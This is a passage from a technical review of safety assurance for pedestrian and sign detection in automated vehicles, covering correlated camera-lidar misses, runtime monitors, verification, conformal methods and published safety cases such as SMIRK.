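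*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* contains an example of the optimistic calculation. Two cameras with different detection algorithms each find 85% of vehicles, and the template derives a 2% chance that both miss a vehicle, provided that tests show that the failures are independent. If the failures had a correlation of 0.3, the chance would be about 6%.

### Measured correlations

Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, ran a camera detector and a lidar detector separately on nuScenes and recorded which of them found each of 187,544 labelled objects. The last two columns of this table follow from their percentages:

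| Objects | Camera missed | Lidar missed | Both missed | Both, if independent | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 57.9% | 50.8% | 37.1% | 29.4% | 0.31 |
| Bicycles | 64.5% | 60.2% | 46.0% | 38.8% | 0.31 |
| Cars | 42.6% | 28.3% | 23.0% | 12.1% | 0.49 |
| All classes, within 10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 5.2% | 2.9% | 0.16 |
| All classes, beyond 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 58.3% | 47.9% | 0.51 |

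The lidar detector found 36% of the pedestrians that the camera detector missed, so the second sensor helps. If the misses had been independent, it would have found 49% of them. Distance is one reason both detectors miss the same object, because a distant object covers few pixels and returns few laser points. This probably explains why the correlation between misses is lowest among objects within 10 metres.

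The miss rates are high partly because of the scoring. Cao and colleagues counted an object as found only if the boxes, seen from above, had an IoU of more than 0.3. If a pedestrian's box is 60 centimetres square, a detection 33 centimetres to one side counts as a miss. The data also contain no radar measurements. They have no weather or lighting information for individual objects, so they can't be used to measure how often both detectors miss people in the dark or in rain.

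An engineer also cannot use the correlation of 0.31 in the formula for a detector that misses one person in 1,000, because better training may remove mostly the misses that only one sensor makes. The few remaining misses could then involve people who are difficult for both sensors to detect, and the correlation would be higher.

Gottschalk and colleagues measured how much developing networks separately reduces the correlation between their errors, using small networks that classify handwritten letters and thumbnail photographs. When two networks were trained on the same images, the correlation was 0.71 on letters and about 0.74 on photographs. Training them on separate images lowered these to about 0.58 and 0.65, while using a different network design or different starting weights made almost no difference. Giving the networks views of an object from different directions, as a stand-in for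 different sensors, reduced the correlation more, but the errors were still not close to independent. Training the networks to make different mistakes reduced the average correlation to zero but made the individual networks less accurate.

These toy experiments show that assigning two detectors to separate teams is weak evidence of independence if both teams use the same data, but they do not give a correlation for camera and lidar.

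Redundancy would greatly reduce the number of test images needed if the channels were independent. Gottschalk and colleagues estimate that, on their most favourable assumptions, a direct test of a perception system would need 1.5 trillion labelled images. Two independent channels would reduce this to 52 million, but a correlation of 0.01 between them would raise it to 37 billion. Showing that the correlation is low enough would take about as many images as the direct test, because it requires counting how often both channels miss the same person, which redundancy is supposed to make rare.

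### Fusion networks and shared faults

Many research systems feed all sensor data into a single network. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) points out that the sensors in such a design have overlapping fields of view, but the sensing subsystems are not independent. *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (2022) reports that the fusion networks of the time found no objects when all lidar points were missing, even though their cameras still worked. *Reliability-Driven LiDAR-Camera Fusion for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2025) shows that BEVFusion also performs poorly without lidar input and describes a network that relies more on the camera in such cases.

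Keeping the channels separate reduces accuracy somewhat. In the experiments by Cao and colleagues, combining only the final scores of two detectors gave a mean average precision of 66.7, compared with 72.1 for the best network that fused the data earlier. A developer could use the fusion network for ordinary driving and keep a separate lidar channel for emergency braking.

Faults can also affect channels that use different physics. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* lists calibration drift from vibration and heat, and unsynchronised sensor clocks. If a lidar turns by one degree relative to the camera, its measurements of a person 40 metres away shift by 70 centimetres, more than the width of a body. If its data arrive a tenth of a second late at 50 km/h, they are off by 1.4 metres. Software that requires both sensors to agree on a position may then discard two correct detections.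 Most public datasets of adverse conditions cover weather but not these faults, so the paper provides 94 routines for injecting faults into recorded camera, lidar and radar data.

### The dispute over camera-only cars

Tesla relies on cameras alone, while Waymo combines cameras, lidar and radar. Supporters of camera-only cars argue that people drive by sight, that cameras are cheap, and that software using several sensors has to choose between them when their readings conflict. *3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2021), a survey of detection methods, however, warns against relying too heavily on a single sensor.

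The objection about disagreement is partly valid, since a car that brakes whenever any sensor reports an obstacle will brake more often for obstacles that aren't there. But the software can also use a disagreement to detect that one of the sensors is wrong. If the woman's score at dusk is too low in every camera, a camera-only car has no disagreement to reveal the error.

The nuScenes results favour adding lidar but do not settle the dispute, because they come from one research detector and the scoring requires accurate distances, which puts cameras at a disadvantage. A production network with more training data might miss far fewer people. In the safety case, the choice of sensors mainly affects which argument the developer can make. Darkness and glare can affect all cameras that face the same way, so the developer of a camera-only car can claim little credit for redundancy and has to show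 directly that the detector rarely misses anyone. A supervising driver serves as a second channel, but a driverless camera-only car has none.

### Uncertainty estimates

A runtime monitor needs a sign that the detector may be wrong. The simplest is the detector's confidence score, but it tends to be too high. Aravantinos and Schlicht, in *Making the Relationship between Uncertainty Estimation and Safety Less Uncertain*, attribute this to training, in which every label assigns a probability of 100% to one class. Developers can correct the scores after training, using separate data. They can also run the network several times with some of its connections randomly switched off, or train several networks from different starting weights. Widely differing results indicate high uncertainty, but a moving car may not have enough computing time for the extra runs.

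Most of these estimates describe a detection, so they help little when the detector returns nothing for a person. The woman at dusk is an easier case because she has a candidate below the threshold. A monitor could flag the disagreement if four networks gave her scores of 0.22, 0.28, 0.45 and 0.51, but it would flag nothing if all four gave her 0.02, because the networks would agree.

Aravantinos and Schlicht argue that a safety engineer needs to know whether a particular fault has occurred, such as a missed pedestrian, and what share of these faults the monitor catches, rather than a precise probability. ISO 26262 calls this share diagnostic coverage. If a detector misses one pedestrian in 1,000 and the monitor catches 90% of the misses, one pedestrian in 10,000 is missed without an alarm. The common-cause calculation applies here too, because coverage measures how often the monitor works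 when the detector has failed. A monitor that uses the same camera image as the detector may have its lowest coverage in dark scenes, where it is most needed.

They also compare a network's errors to random hardware failures, since shifting a pedestrian slightly in the image can change the result unpredictably. The comparison justifies checking the detector while the car drives, but the failure rate still isn't constant because it depends on where the fleet drives.

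### Unfamiliar images and predicted misses

Another type of monitor checks for images unlike the training data. One method stores the network's internal features for the training images and measures the distance from a new image's features to the nearest stored ones. If the distance is large, the monitor rejects the image. SMIRK, an emergency braking system whose safety case the next section examines, contains a monitor for unfamiliar inputs.

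However, a detector can miss people in familiar images, and an unfamiliar image is not necessarily dangerous. Zimmermann and colleagues tested three such monitors on ordinary COCO photographs. YOLOv8 found 64.3% of the people without a monitor and at most 65.5% of those in the images the monitors accepted, hardly more than if the monitors had rejected images at random.

Their own monitor, Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction (KGFP), predicts misses directly. For training, they labelled an image "unsafe" if YOLOv8 had missed at least one person in it. KGFP combines the detector's internal features with those of DINO, a general-purpose image network that learned from unlabelled pictures. It converts the result and DINO's description of the image into two lists of 64 numbers and treats each list as a direction in space. If the angle between the directions is more than about 33 degrees, KGFP rejects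 the image. The table shows the share of people that YOLOv8 found in the accepted images:

| Images | No monitor | Nearest neighbours | KGFP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary COCO photographs | 64.3% | 65.1% | 84.5% |
| Bad weather | 66.1% | 68.3% | 71.4% |
| Average of six unfamiliar domains | 29.1% | 32.8% | 34.2% |

The improvement on ordinary photographs is large, but most of it disappears on unfamiliar images. The paper's conclusion gives 85% for unfamiliar domains as well, which contradicts its results.

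KGFP raises recall by removing difficult images from the count, and the detector finds no additional people. Zimmermann and colleagues do not report how many images are removed, but their figures imply a minimum for the number of people in them. Out of 1,000 people, the detector finds 643. Even if all 643 were in accepted images, the 84.5% recall on those images means they would contain 761 people. At least 239 people, or 24%, must therefore be in rejected images. The detector would still miss 118 of the 761 without any alarm.

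Zimmermann and colleagues set the monitor to reject 5% of the images in which the detector had found everyone. At ten images per second, that would mean a false alarm every two seconds on average, although in traffic the alarms would probably come in clusters. They leave the monitor's running time to later work, but it matters because the car has to run DINO as well as the detector.

### What a moving car can do after an alarm

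A program that sorts photographs can set a doubtful image aside, but a car keeps moving whether or not it accepts an image. At 50 km/h, it covers 1.4 metres before the next one arrives. Zimmermann and colleagues mention responding with a manoeuvre that brings the car to a safe state or a request to a human operator. A remote operator could hardly take over within the 1.4 seconds that remain for the woman at dusk. A car that stopped at every alarm would do so every few seconds, and on a motorway this could cause a collision.

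Slowing down moderately is more practical. For the car at dusk, slowing from 50 to 30 km/h shortens the stopping distance from 21 to 9 metres. This helps even though KGFP does not indicate where in the image the missed person is. The software could also wait for several alarms in a row before slowing the car, though this would use up some of the remaining time. If the alarms persist, as they might in fog, the car has probably left its operational design domain and should stop at a suitable place. Where a driver is responsible, the car can warn the driver instead, but it has to do so early enough. The US inquiry into Tesla's low-visibility warnings concerns this timing.

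A safety case therefore has to cover the car's response to an alarm as well as the monitor. The developer needs to know how many dangerous misses trigger an alarm early enough for the response to prevent a collision, and how often the car slows down unnecessarily.

### Formal verification of the network

Formal verification tries to prove a statement about every image in a defined set, usually all images that differ only slightly from a given one. Suppose a detector gives a pedestrian in a photograph a score of 0.60. The statement might be that the score stays above 0.30 even if every pixel value changes by up to 2 on the scale from 0 to 255.

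One method calculates with ranges instead of single numbers. For example, a unit in the network might compute 2*a* − 3*b* from two values, *a* = 0.50 and *b* = 0.30, each of which may vary by 0.01. The lowest result is 2 × 0.49 − 3 × 0.31 = 0.05 and the highest is 2 × 0.51 − 3 × 0.29 = 0.15. If the next step requires only a positive number, every combination of *a* and *b* in these ranges meets the requirement, so nobody has to test them one by one.

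However, the ranges widen from layer to layer because the method adds up worst cases that may never occur together. After many layers, the range for the score might be 0.01 to 0.99, which is too wide to prove anything. More exact methods avoid this but take longer. In *Perception Simplex*, Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) point out that verifying even simple properties of a neural network is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case. They add that researchers have verified deep networks only for small sets of inputs.

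A successful proof covers a vast number of images, but all of them show the same person in the same pose on the same street. A different coat changes the pixels far more than the proof allows. For the woman at dusk, verification could even prove that the detector misses her in all of these images. The method can support a claim that slight sensor noise will not change the result for particular tested images, but it cannot show that the detector finds pedestrians in general.

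### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a statistical guarantee about a detector without examining its weights. Suppose a developer takes 999 pedestrians that the detector found in images not used for training. For each one, the developer measures how far the true box extends beyond the predicted box. If the 950th smallest value is 8 pixels, the car's software enlarges every future box by 8 pixels on each side. The next pedestrian's true box then has at least a 95% probability of lying within the enlarged box.

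The guarantee follows from ranking the 1,000 pedestrians' values. If the new pedestrian comes from the same source as the other 999, her value is equally likely to take any rank, so it has at least a 95% chance of being among the lowest 950. This holds for both good and bad detectors, but a bad one gets a wider margin.

The enlarged boxes give a planner a justified safety margin around detected people, but they don't help with a missed pedestrian, who has no box to enlarge. The 95% is also an average, so the guarantee would still hold if coverage were 96% for most people and 46% for the 2% who wear dark coats.

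A related method, conformal risk control, can limit misses. The developer lowers the confidence threshold until

(*n R* + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ *α*

where *R* is the average miss rate on *n* calibration images and *α* is the limit. The added 1 allows for the worst possible result on the next image. The limit can therefore never be lower than 1/(*n* + 1), and a promise of one miss in a million needs about a million independent calibration images. The method also places no limit on false positives, so the threshold it selects may be too low for use in a car.

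All these guarantees assume that new data resemble the calibration data. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, note that earlier applications to camera detectors took calibration and test images from the same dataset. To see what happens when conditions change, they used a related method called Learn then Test. They had groups of four lidar networks detect cars and rejected detections that failed an uncertainty threshold, to keep wrong detections within a set share of those accepted.

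With a 10% limit on the share of wrong detections, thresholds chosen at close range or in clear weather often failed at long range or in rain. In one example, the share rose from 9% in clear weather to 17% in rain. A standard measure of how well the uncertainty estimate separates right from wrong detections improved slightly at the same time, from 0.844 to 0.856, so a developer relying on it would have missed the problem.

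At the stricter 1% limit on false positives, thresholds that still worked after conditions changed rejected at least 71% of correct detections. The planner never receives the cars in those detections, so the system meets the limit by missing real ones.

These results treat every lidar frame as independent. Successive frames show the same cars, so Patel and Jung repeated the analysis with whole recordings as the unit. To confirm the 1% limit, they would have needed at least 368 independent recordings for each condition, all without an accepted error. Their nuScenes test set had 67, of which 9 to 12 were in rain. A developer can calibrate separately for rain, darkness and long range, but has to collect enough recordings for each.

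### A lidar check with provable limits

Bansal and colleagues leave the neural detector unverified and add a second obstacle detector that is simple enough to analyse. If the second detector finds an obstacle in the car's path that the neural detector has missed, the car brakes. The second detector does not classify the obstacle, because avoiding a collision does not require identifying the object.

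The method uses lidar beams that point downwards at fixed angles, one above the other. The line between two neighbouring measurement points has a slope of 0° on level ground and 90° on a vertical surface. The program marks an obstacle when the slope changes by more than 10° from one line to the next. Suppose two beams hit an upright obstacle, and the line from the last ground point to the first point on the obstacle has a slope of *x*. The slope then changes by *x* at the ground point and by 90° − *x* at the obstacle point. These changes add up to 90°, so at least one of them is 45° or more, and the program always marks the obstacle.

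For an obstacle that only one beam hits, the proof adds a condition on height and distance. Bansal and colleagues use this condition to calculate how tall an obstacle must be at each distance for the program to be certain to detect it. For the main lidar in Waymo's public dataset, this height is under half a metre within 75 metres. The guarantee therefore covers a standing adult but may exclude a person lying on the road far ahead.

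The detection distance leads to a maximum safe speed:

*v* = √((*aL*)² + 2*aD*) − *aL*

where *a* is the braking, *L* the delay and *D* the distance available for stopping. In their simulation, with 7.5 m/s² and a delay of 0.01 seconds, the limit was 17.7 m/s, or 64 km/h. This corresponds to a *D* of about 21 metres. The delay is unrealistically short, since the safety software alone took up to 0.048 seconds and brakes need time to build up pressure. With half a second, the limit falls to 52 km/h.

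The proof holds only if the laser light returns to the sensor and at least one beam hits the ground in front of the obstacle. Bansal and colleagues estimate that haze cuts the lidar's range to a tenth and dense fog to a hundredth. With the simulation's 100-metre lidar and a half-second delay, the safe speed would be about 32 km/h in haze and walking pace in fog. The proof also covers only obstacles that are stationary or moving away, so it would not cover the woman as she steps off the kerb. It covers the step that separates obstacles from the ground, but not the later steps that group the points and filter out noise, which could still discard a real obstacle.

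On 16 clear-weather scenes from Waymo's dataset, an automatic comparison showed that the program had detected 7,402 of 7,565 obstacles that posed a risk of collision. Bansal and colleagues inspected the other 163 by hand. They attributed 153 to inaccurate labels and 10 to a single vehicle that the program had divided into two boxes, and concluded that there were no real misses. Many of the 7,565 obstacles are the same object in successive images. If each scene counts as one trial, finding no misses in 16 scenes is compatible with a miss in up to 17% of scenes. The evaluation did not measure how often the program would brake unnecessarily. Bansal and colleagues also ran simulations in which they deleted the obstacle ahead from the neural detector's output. Below 64 km/h, the outcomes were the same as for a car that braked from the first moment.

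The design would probably not have prevented the crash in Tempe, because the safety layer intervenes only when the neural detector has missed an obstacle. Uber's system had detected the pedestrian but predicted her path wrongly.

### Which claims an engineer can make now

The three kinds of guarantee apply to very different sets of inputs:

| Method | Guarantee | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Formal verification | The result stays within stated limits | Every image very close to a tested one |
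| Conformal methods | The average error stays below a stated limit | New data that resemble the calibration data |
| Provable lidar check | The program separates the obstacle from the ground | Obstacles of sufficient size, in clear enough air |

Of these, the lidar check is the most useful for a safety case today. Once tests have covered the filtering steps and the brakes, an engineer can use it to argue that a car travelling below a stated speed will stop for a stationary obstacle that its neural detector has missed. Conformal prediction can justify the margin around detected objects in conditions for which there is enough calibration data. Formal verification is still too limited to support a claim about pedestrian detection.

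An engineer can also claim credit for a second sensor, as long as the claim is based on how often both sensors miss the same person, not on the product of their separate miss rates. An alarm from a monitor like KGFP can justify driving more slowly, but the absence of an alarm is poor evidence that the road is clear. For the woman stepping off the kerb, most of the argument has to come from measuring how often camera and lidar both miss people in dark clothing, at dusk and within braking distance.

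## Complete safety cases built around a detector

Test scores, track results, driving records and monitors each support a limited claim about a detector. A safety case has to combine these claims into an argument about the vehicle, and the reasoning that connects them can be flawed even when all the evidence is correct. Two published safety cases, one for a stop-sign detector and one for a system that brakes for pedestrians, are detailed enough to check for such flaws.

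### The AMLAS method

Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, set out a method for building the part of a safety case that concerns a learned component. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, describe its current form. It has six stages, shown here with a pedestrian detector as an invented example:

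| Stage | What the developer has to show | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Which safety requirements fall to the component, and where the vehicle will drive | Find people in the path early enough to brake, in cities, up to 50 km/h |
| Requirements | Measurable limits on performance and robustness that capture those requirements | A maximum miss rate within 40 metres, by day and at dusk |
| Data | Relevant, complete, accurate and balanced data | Enough people in dark coats, correctly labelled |
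| Training | Reasons for each design choice, and good results on internal test data | Why this network and this threshold |
| Verification | Good results on data the developers never used | New streets, new people, many of them hard to see |
| Deployment | The same performance in the car, and a way to notice when conditions change | Tests on the car's own computer |

Developers usually draw the argument as a tree. The top claim might be, for example, that the detector satisfies its safety requirements in the stated environment. Smaller claims support it, and each branch ends in a piece of evidence, such as a test report. The tree also shows the context in which the claims hold and the assumptions behind them. One assumption in AMLAS is that the analysis of the whole vehicle has found the right requirements for the component. If the analysts overlooked skateboarders, the car could hit one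 even when every branch of the tree is complete.

Under AMLAS, training data should be balanced, but verification data should contain more than the usual share of difficult cases, and people outside the development team should collect it. The extra difficult cases make the test harder, but they also mean the developer cannot convert the resulting miss rate into a rate per mile without knowing how often each difficult case occurs on the road.

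Paterson and colleagues leave several questions open, including how to define precise metrics for the requirements and how to justify the data criteria on safety grounds. The stop-sign example shows why defining precise metrics matters.

### A stop-sign detector

*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) applies the industry's standard for AI in road vehicles to a camera that detects traffic signs in Britain. The British Standards Institution published the example, and Paterson and colleagues use the same one to explain AMLAS.

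The argument begins with the vehicle. Safety analysts decide how many stop signs it may miss per 1,000 miles and how many it will meet over that distance, which gives a permitted probability of missing any one sign. They also consider the camera's frame rate, the car's speed and its brakes. From this Hawkins derives three requirements for the detector:

- It detects a stop sign on the planned path, in the correct location, in 95% of the frames in which one exists within 80 metres.
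- It reports a stop sign where there is none in less than 1% of frames. (Hawkins's own wording is ambiguous, and this is the version Paterson and colleagues give.)
- It places the sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

The next step replaces all three with a single number, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. A robustness requirement then sets the same minimum across 1,728 combinations of conditions, made up of four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three levels each of ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign.

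The developers have about 52,000 images of 43 kinds of sign, or roughly 1,200 per kind if evenly divided. They are supposed to have samples of every viable combination, so even if many combinations never occur, most of the rest would have very few real images. The developers add synthetic images where heavy rain is too rare. One requirement asks for equal numbers of every sign in the British regulations, but all the original images come from Germany. The developers remove signs that do not exist in Britain, but this does not supply the British signs that Germany lacks. Stop signs also normally stand on the right of the road in Germany and on the left in Britain.

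The developers train many versions of a YOLO detector, starting from the weights of a network built for an autonomous truck, and choose the one with the best trade-off between misses and false detections. They concentrate verification on fog, which is difficult for the car's camera. Their stated aim is to show that the detector finds stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent human driver. The evidence is a graph on which the chosen model keeps its score of 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5. Hawkins does not convert this level into metres of visibility or report how well people see stop signs in the same images. Paterson and colleagues label their version of the graph "illustrative".

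The British example ends once the component is verified. Paterson and colleagues add a deployment stage. The car's computer needs a lighter version of the software that stores the weights less precisely, so the developers have to repeat the verification on that computer.

### From 95% of frames to a car that stops

No value is given for the permitted number of missed signs per 1,000 miles, so nobody can check whether 95% of frames is enough to meet it. A hypothetical example shows how widely the possible answers differ. A car drives towards a stop sign at 50 km/h with a camera that takes ten images per second. It covers the last 80 metres in 5.8 seconds, during which the camera takes 58 images. To stop comfortably, braking at 3 m/s² after a half-second delay, the car has to decide 39 metres before the sign, when the camera has taken about 30 of those images.

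The detector satisfies the requirement whether or not its missed frames cluster, but the outcome depends on clustering, as it does with pedestrians. If the misses are independent, the detector will practically never miss a sign in all 30 frames. If it instead misses the same 5% of signs in every image, perhaps because they are faded or half behind a branch, the car drives past one stop sign in 20.

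Counting frames also gives slow traffic too much weight. In a one-minute queue, a car collects 600 images of the same sign. If the detector finds that sign every time, but finds the next one only after missing it in all 30 images taken while the car could still brake comfortably, it has still found a sign in more than 95% of frames.

With the same gentle braking and delay, 80 metres is enough up to about 74 km/h, but the limit on many British country roads is 60 mph (97 km/h). Hawkins notes that the distance rests on an assumed maximum speed but does not say what that speed is.

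Using average precision further weakens the argument, because a detector can score 0.90 and still violate the requirements that score is meant to represent. A detector that finds stop signs in 90% of frames and never reports a false one has an average precision of 0.90, but it misses them in 10% of frames, twice as many as the first requirement allows.

The position requirement has a similar gap. A stop sign 75 centimetres wide and 80 metres away is about 9.4 pixels wide in a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels. If the detected box is one pixel too small in both width and height, its IoU with the true box is still about 0.8, which counts as a good match. But software that estimates distance from the sign's size would place it almost 90 metres away, an error of nearly 10 metres where the requirement allows 1.2. The safety argument has to show that a box with a sufficient IoU satisfies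 the distance requirement, but Hawkins instead asks developers to show that a box with too low an IoU violates it.

The limit on false detections, 1% of frames, allows six false stop signs per minute at ten images per second, and the rest of the car must handle them. Software can remove isolated errors by requiring several detections in a row, but an advertising board that resembles a stop sign may produce a false detection in every image.

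A requirement stated per sign would support the vehicle-level claim much better. If a car meets 20 stop signs per 1,000 miles and may miss only one per 100,000 miles, the detector must find at least 1,999 of every 2,000 signs in time to brake. By the 3/*n* rule, showing this requires testing 6,000 different signs without a failure. Dong and colleagues propose deriving such component targets with a HAZOP and a quantitative fault tree, and checking the target for the whole system against human performance or an equivalent system without machine learning.

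Hawkins presents the example as a single pass through a process that real developers would repeat many times. The example shows which documents a safety case needs and how they refer to one another, but a reviewer who checked only that every document existed would not notice that the numbers in them are not linked to each other.

### SMIRK, an emergency brake in a simulator

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete AMLAS safety case, published with the software and 185 gigabytes of images. SMIRK is a pedestrian emergency braking system that exists only in a driving simulator. Its operational design domain is deliberately small: a country road in clear daylight, speeds up to 70 km/h, no other traffic, and at most one upright pedestrian, either standing still or moving in a straight line at constant speed.

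When the radar detects an object less than four seconds from a collision, a YOLOv5 detector checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, an anomaly detector checks whether the area around the bounding box resembles the training data. It compresses and reconstructs the area, and a large reconstruction error suggests something unfamiliar. If the detection passes this check and a final one against simple rules, such as that pedestrians must be on the ground, the car brakes as hard as it can.

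An alarm from the anomaly detector prevents braking, whereas the monitors described earlier would make a car slow down. This follows from the hazard analysis, in which Borg and colleagues judged that an attentive driver can usually brake for a pedestrian SMIRK has missed but can do nothing about sudden braking for no reason. The same reasoning would not hold in a driverless car.

Most of the requirements are numerical. All the results except the last come from 208,884 images that the developers had not used, with the anomaly detector switched on. Borg and colleagues measured the processing speed separately, while running the whole system in the simulator:

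| Requirement | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | At least 93% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 3.2% |
| False positives per 100 images, within 80 m | At most 0.1 | 0.015 |
| Runs of five images with no more than one miss | At least 99% | 97.7% |
| Error in position | At most 50 cm | At most 12.8 cm |
| Images processed per second | At least 10 | At least 19 |

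SMIRK fails the requirement in the fourth row, although Borg and colleagues conclude that it meets all its requirements. The written requirement is 99%, but the test report compares the result with a limit of 97%. This requirement comes closest to what braking needs, since it limits repeated misses of the same person. The first result looks worse than it is, because the calculation includes images without a pedestrian. SMIRK found 98.0% of the pedestrians present within 80 metres.

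The anomaly detector caused the shortfall. Without it, 99.9% of the runs met the criterion. Within 80 metres, the detector cut false positives from 330 to 23 but raised misses from 210 to 2,972. All the additional misses were within 50 metres, and 92% of them involved one figure, a male construction worker, whose miss rate rose from 0.08% to 3.8%. The three figures in the training data wore casual or business clothes, so his work clothes probably registered as an anomaly. Real cars have also had trouble with the reflective clothing of road workers. Once SMIRK rejects an object as an anomaly, it keeps rejecting it, so a single wrong rejection cancels braking for that person.

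The test used many images but very few different pedestrians. The simulator provided eight human figures. Three were used for development, two for internal testing and three for verification: a woman in business clothes, a child and the construction worker. SMIRK is required to identify pedestrians whatever their appearance, but the independent evidence that it does so comes from only the three verification figures.

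SMIRK did worse than its average on some groups of pedestrians. It missed 22% of those whose bounding box touched the edge of the image, where part of the body may be out of view. It missed 0.6% of the children within 80 metres and 24% of those farther away, who are outside its design domain.

Borg and colleagues then tested the whole system. They chose 25 of the 2,430 possible combinations of conditions, so that every pair of conditions appeared in at least one scenario. SMIRK braked in all 25 scenarios and avoided a collision in 23. It never braked for the cubes, spheres, cones and pyramids that crossed the road in 13 other scenarios. Even if the 25 scenarios were a random sample, braking in all of them would be compatible with a failure to brake in up to 11% of cases.

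One of the two collisions is hard to explain. The pedestrian starts 20 metres ahead and runs towards the car, which is driving at 16 m/s. The car hits her at 15.99 m/s. If she runs at 3 m/s and the car brakes at 8 m/s² from the start, it should hit her at about 3.4 m/s. The test report gives a delay of zero, but this delay is measured from the moment the radar signals a danger. A late signal from the radar would fit both the zero delay and the impact speed.

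Borg and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Apart from moving clouds, the simulated scenery barely changes, so the detector has been exposed to very few things other than pedestrians. Every pedestrian has the same radar signature, and all the other objects share a simpler one. The anomaly detector is so unreliable at close range that SMIRK ignores it within 10 metres. The industrial partners were also reluctant to be named in anything that might suggest liability, so the project largely removed the record of who had contributed what, which Borg and colleagues accept as a threat to validity. They add that nobody should ever use SMIRK in a real vehicle.

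Even so, the safety case serves reviewers as it should, because the counts are public and a reader can find the changed limit and the construction worker without access to the network.

### Four kinds of evidence

A measured failure rate is the most direct evidence about a detector, but no affordable test has enough independent examples to settle the matter. A safety case therefore needs three other kinds of evidence as well. Developers can test for known weaknesses, such as unreliable confidence scores or sensitivity to small changes in the image. They can show that measures taken during development worked, and that safeguards work while the car is driving. The two cases cover these unevenly:

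| Evidence | Stop-sign detector | SMIRK |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rates | Average precision | Misses and false positives by distance |
| Known weaknesses | Artificial haze | Results for children, runners and partly visible people |
| Measures in development | Synthetic images of rain, fog and glare | Training images with cylinders, so that the detector learns to ignore simple shapes |
| Safeguards in use | None | Anomaly detector |

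The additional evidence can make it more plausible that a measured rate will hold on other roads, but engineers cannot quantify its effect. For example, knowing that a detector copes with haze and that its training set includes synthetic rain does not let them calculate how much lower its miss rate will be.

A safeguard against one kind of error can make another kind worse. SMIRK's anomaly detector, which guards against false positives, would seem successful to anyone who measured only those. A developer also has to measure each safeguard's effect on missed detections, separately for each group of people.

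It helps to write the detector's requirement as a contract. For example, the detector guarantees a maximum miss rate for pedestrians who are at least half visible, provided that the camera image is of a specified quality. Other components then have to guarantee that quality and deal with people who are less visible. For the stop-sign detector, the contract would state how many detections the decision software needs and by what distance from the sign. Without that information, detecting the sign in 95% of frames does not show that the car will stop.

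### Components rated as not safety-relevant

Developers build such a safety case only for components that the hazard analysis has marked as relevant to safety. Abbaspour and colleagues at the chip company Qualcomm argue that this selection can leave out dangerous perception software. In their example, a driver-assistance function lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. Its perception software mistakes a similar road alongside a motorway for the motorway. The function becomes available, the driver accepts it, and the car leaves its lane and hits another vehicle.

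Under ISO 26262, the hazard is rated S2 for severity, E2 for exposure and C2 for controllability. The sum is 6, which gives QM (quality management), so ordinary good practice is enough. The severity and controllability ratings stay the same under ISO 21448, but any hazard in which both are above zero requires a closer look at the remaining risk, so the low exposure that led to QM does not exempt this one.

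The argument is sound, because a QM rating concerns malfunctions and indicates little about how well a fault-free network performs. The same applies to a pedestrian detector in a car with a driver, where engineers may lower the ASIL because the driver can brake. But the only evidence is one constructed example without test results, which does not show how often manufacturers make this mistake.

The requirements that Abbaspour and colleagues derive have the same kind of gap as the stop-sign case. The software must judge correctly whether the car is on a suitable road at least 99% of the time, with no more than one false judgement in ten hours. It computes a confidence score at least five times per second. If each score counts as a judgement, 99% accuracy would allow 1,800 errors in ten hours. The two limits are compatible only if a long series of errors counts as one event, and the requirement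 does not include that rule.

### What developers publish and what regulators ask for

UL 4600 is a voluntary standard for driverless vehicles that the American organisation Underwriters Laboratories first published in 2020. Koopman, who reconstructed the Cruise crash, led the drafting. The standard requires a safety case but prescribes neither a sensor nor a maximum miss rate. It lists topics that the case has to address and calls for an independent assessment. It also requires developers to measure whether their claims still hold once the vehicles are in use. For the stop-sign detector, they could measure how many stop signs the fleet drives past without stopping per 100,000 miles. A rise would show that part of the argument was wrong, even if all the documents were in order.

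Companies publish the structure of their safety cases more readily than the evidence. Aurora, which develops driverless trucks, released its safety case framework in 2021. The top claim is that its vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads, supported by claims that they are proficient, fail-safe, continuously improving, resilient and trustworthy. Waymo's 2020 account explains how the company decides that a configuration is ready. Neither document gives miss rates for a detector, so outsiders can judge whether the argument has the right parts but not whether the evidence supports it.

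Regulators are also turning to safety cases. In January 2026 a working party of the UN Economic Commission for Europe approved a draft Global Technical Regulation on automated driving systems. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft took roughly ten years and relies on a safety case instead of a single performance figure. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), manufacturers must have a safety management system, test the driving system virtually, on tracks and on real roads, document that it can perform the entire driving task, and monitor it after it goes on sale. A parallel UN Regulation covers vehicle approval. In a session report published by GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative explains that both texts rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring in use than on strict pass/fail tests.

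*UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (Connected Automated Driving, 2026) reports that the UN's vehicle forum voted for the rules on 24 June 2026. The UN Regulation is not yet in force. In its notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the participating countries until the end of January 2027 to object. The regulation then counts as adopted and enters into force unless more than a fifth of them have objected. Countries such as the United States, which do not take part in the UN's system of vehicle approvals, first have to turn the Global Technical Regulation into national law.

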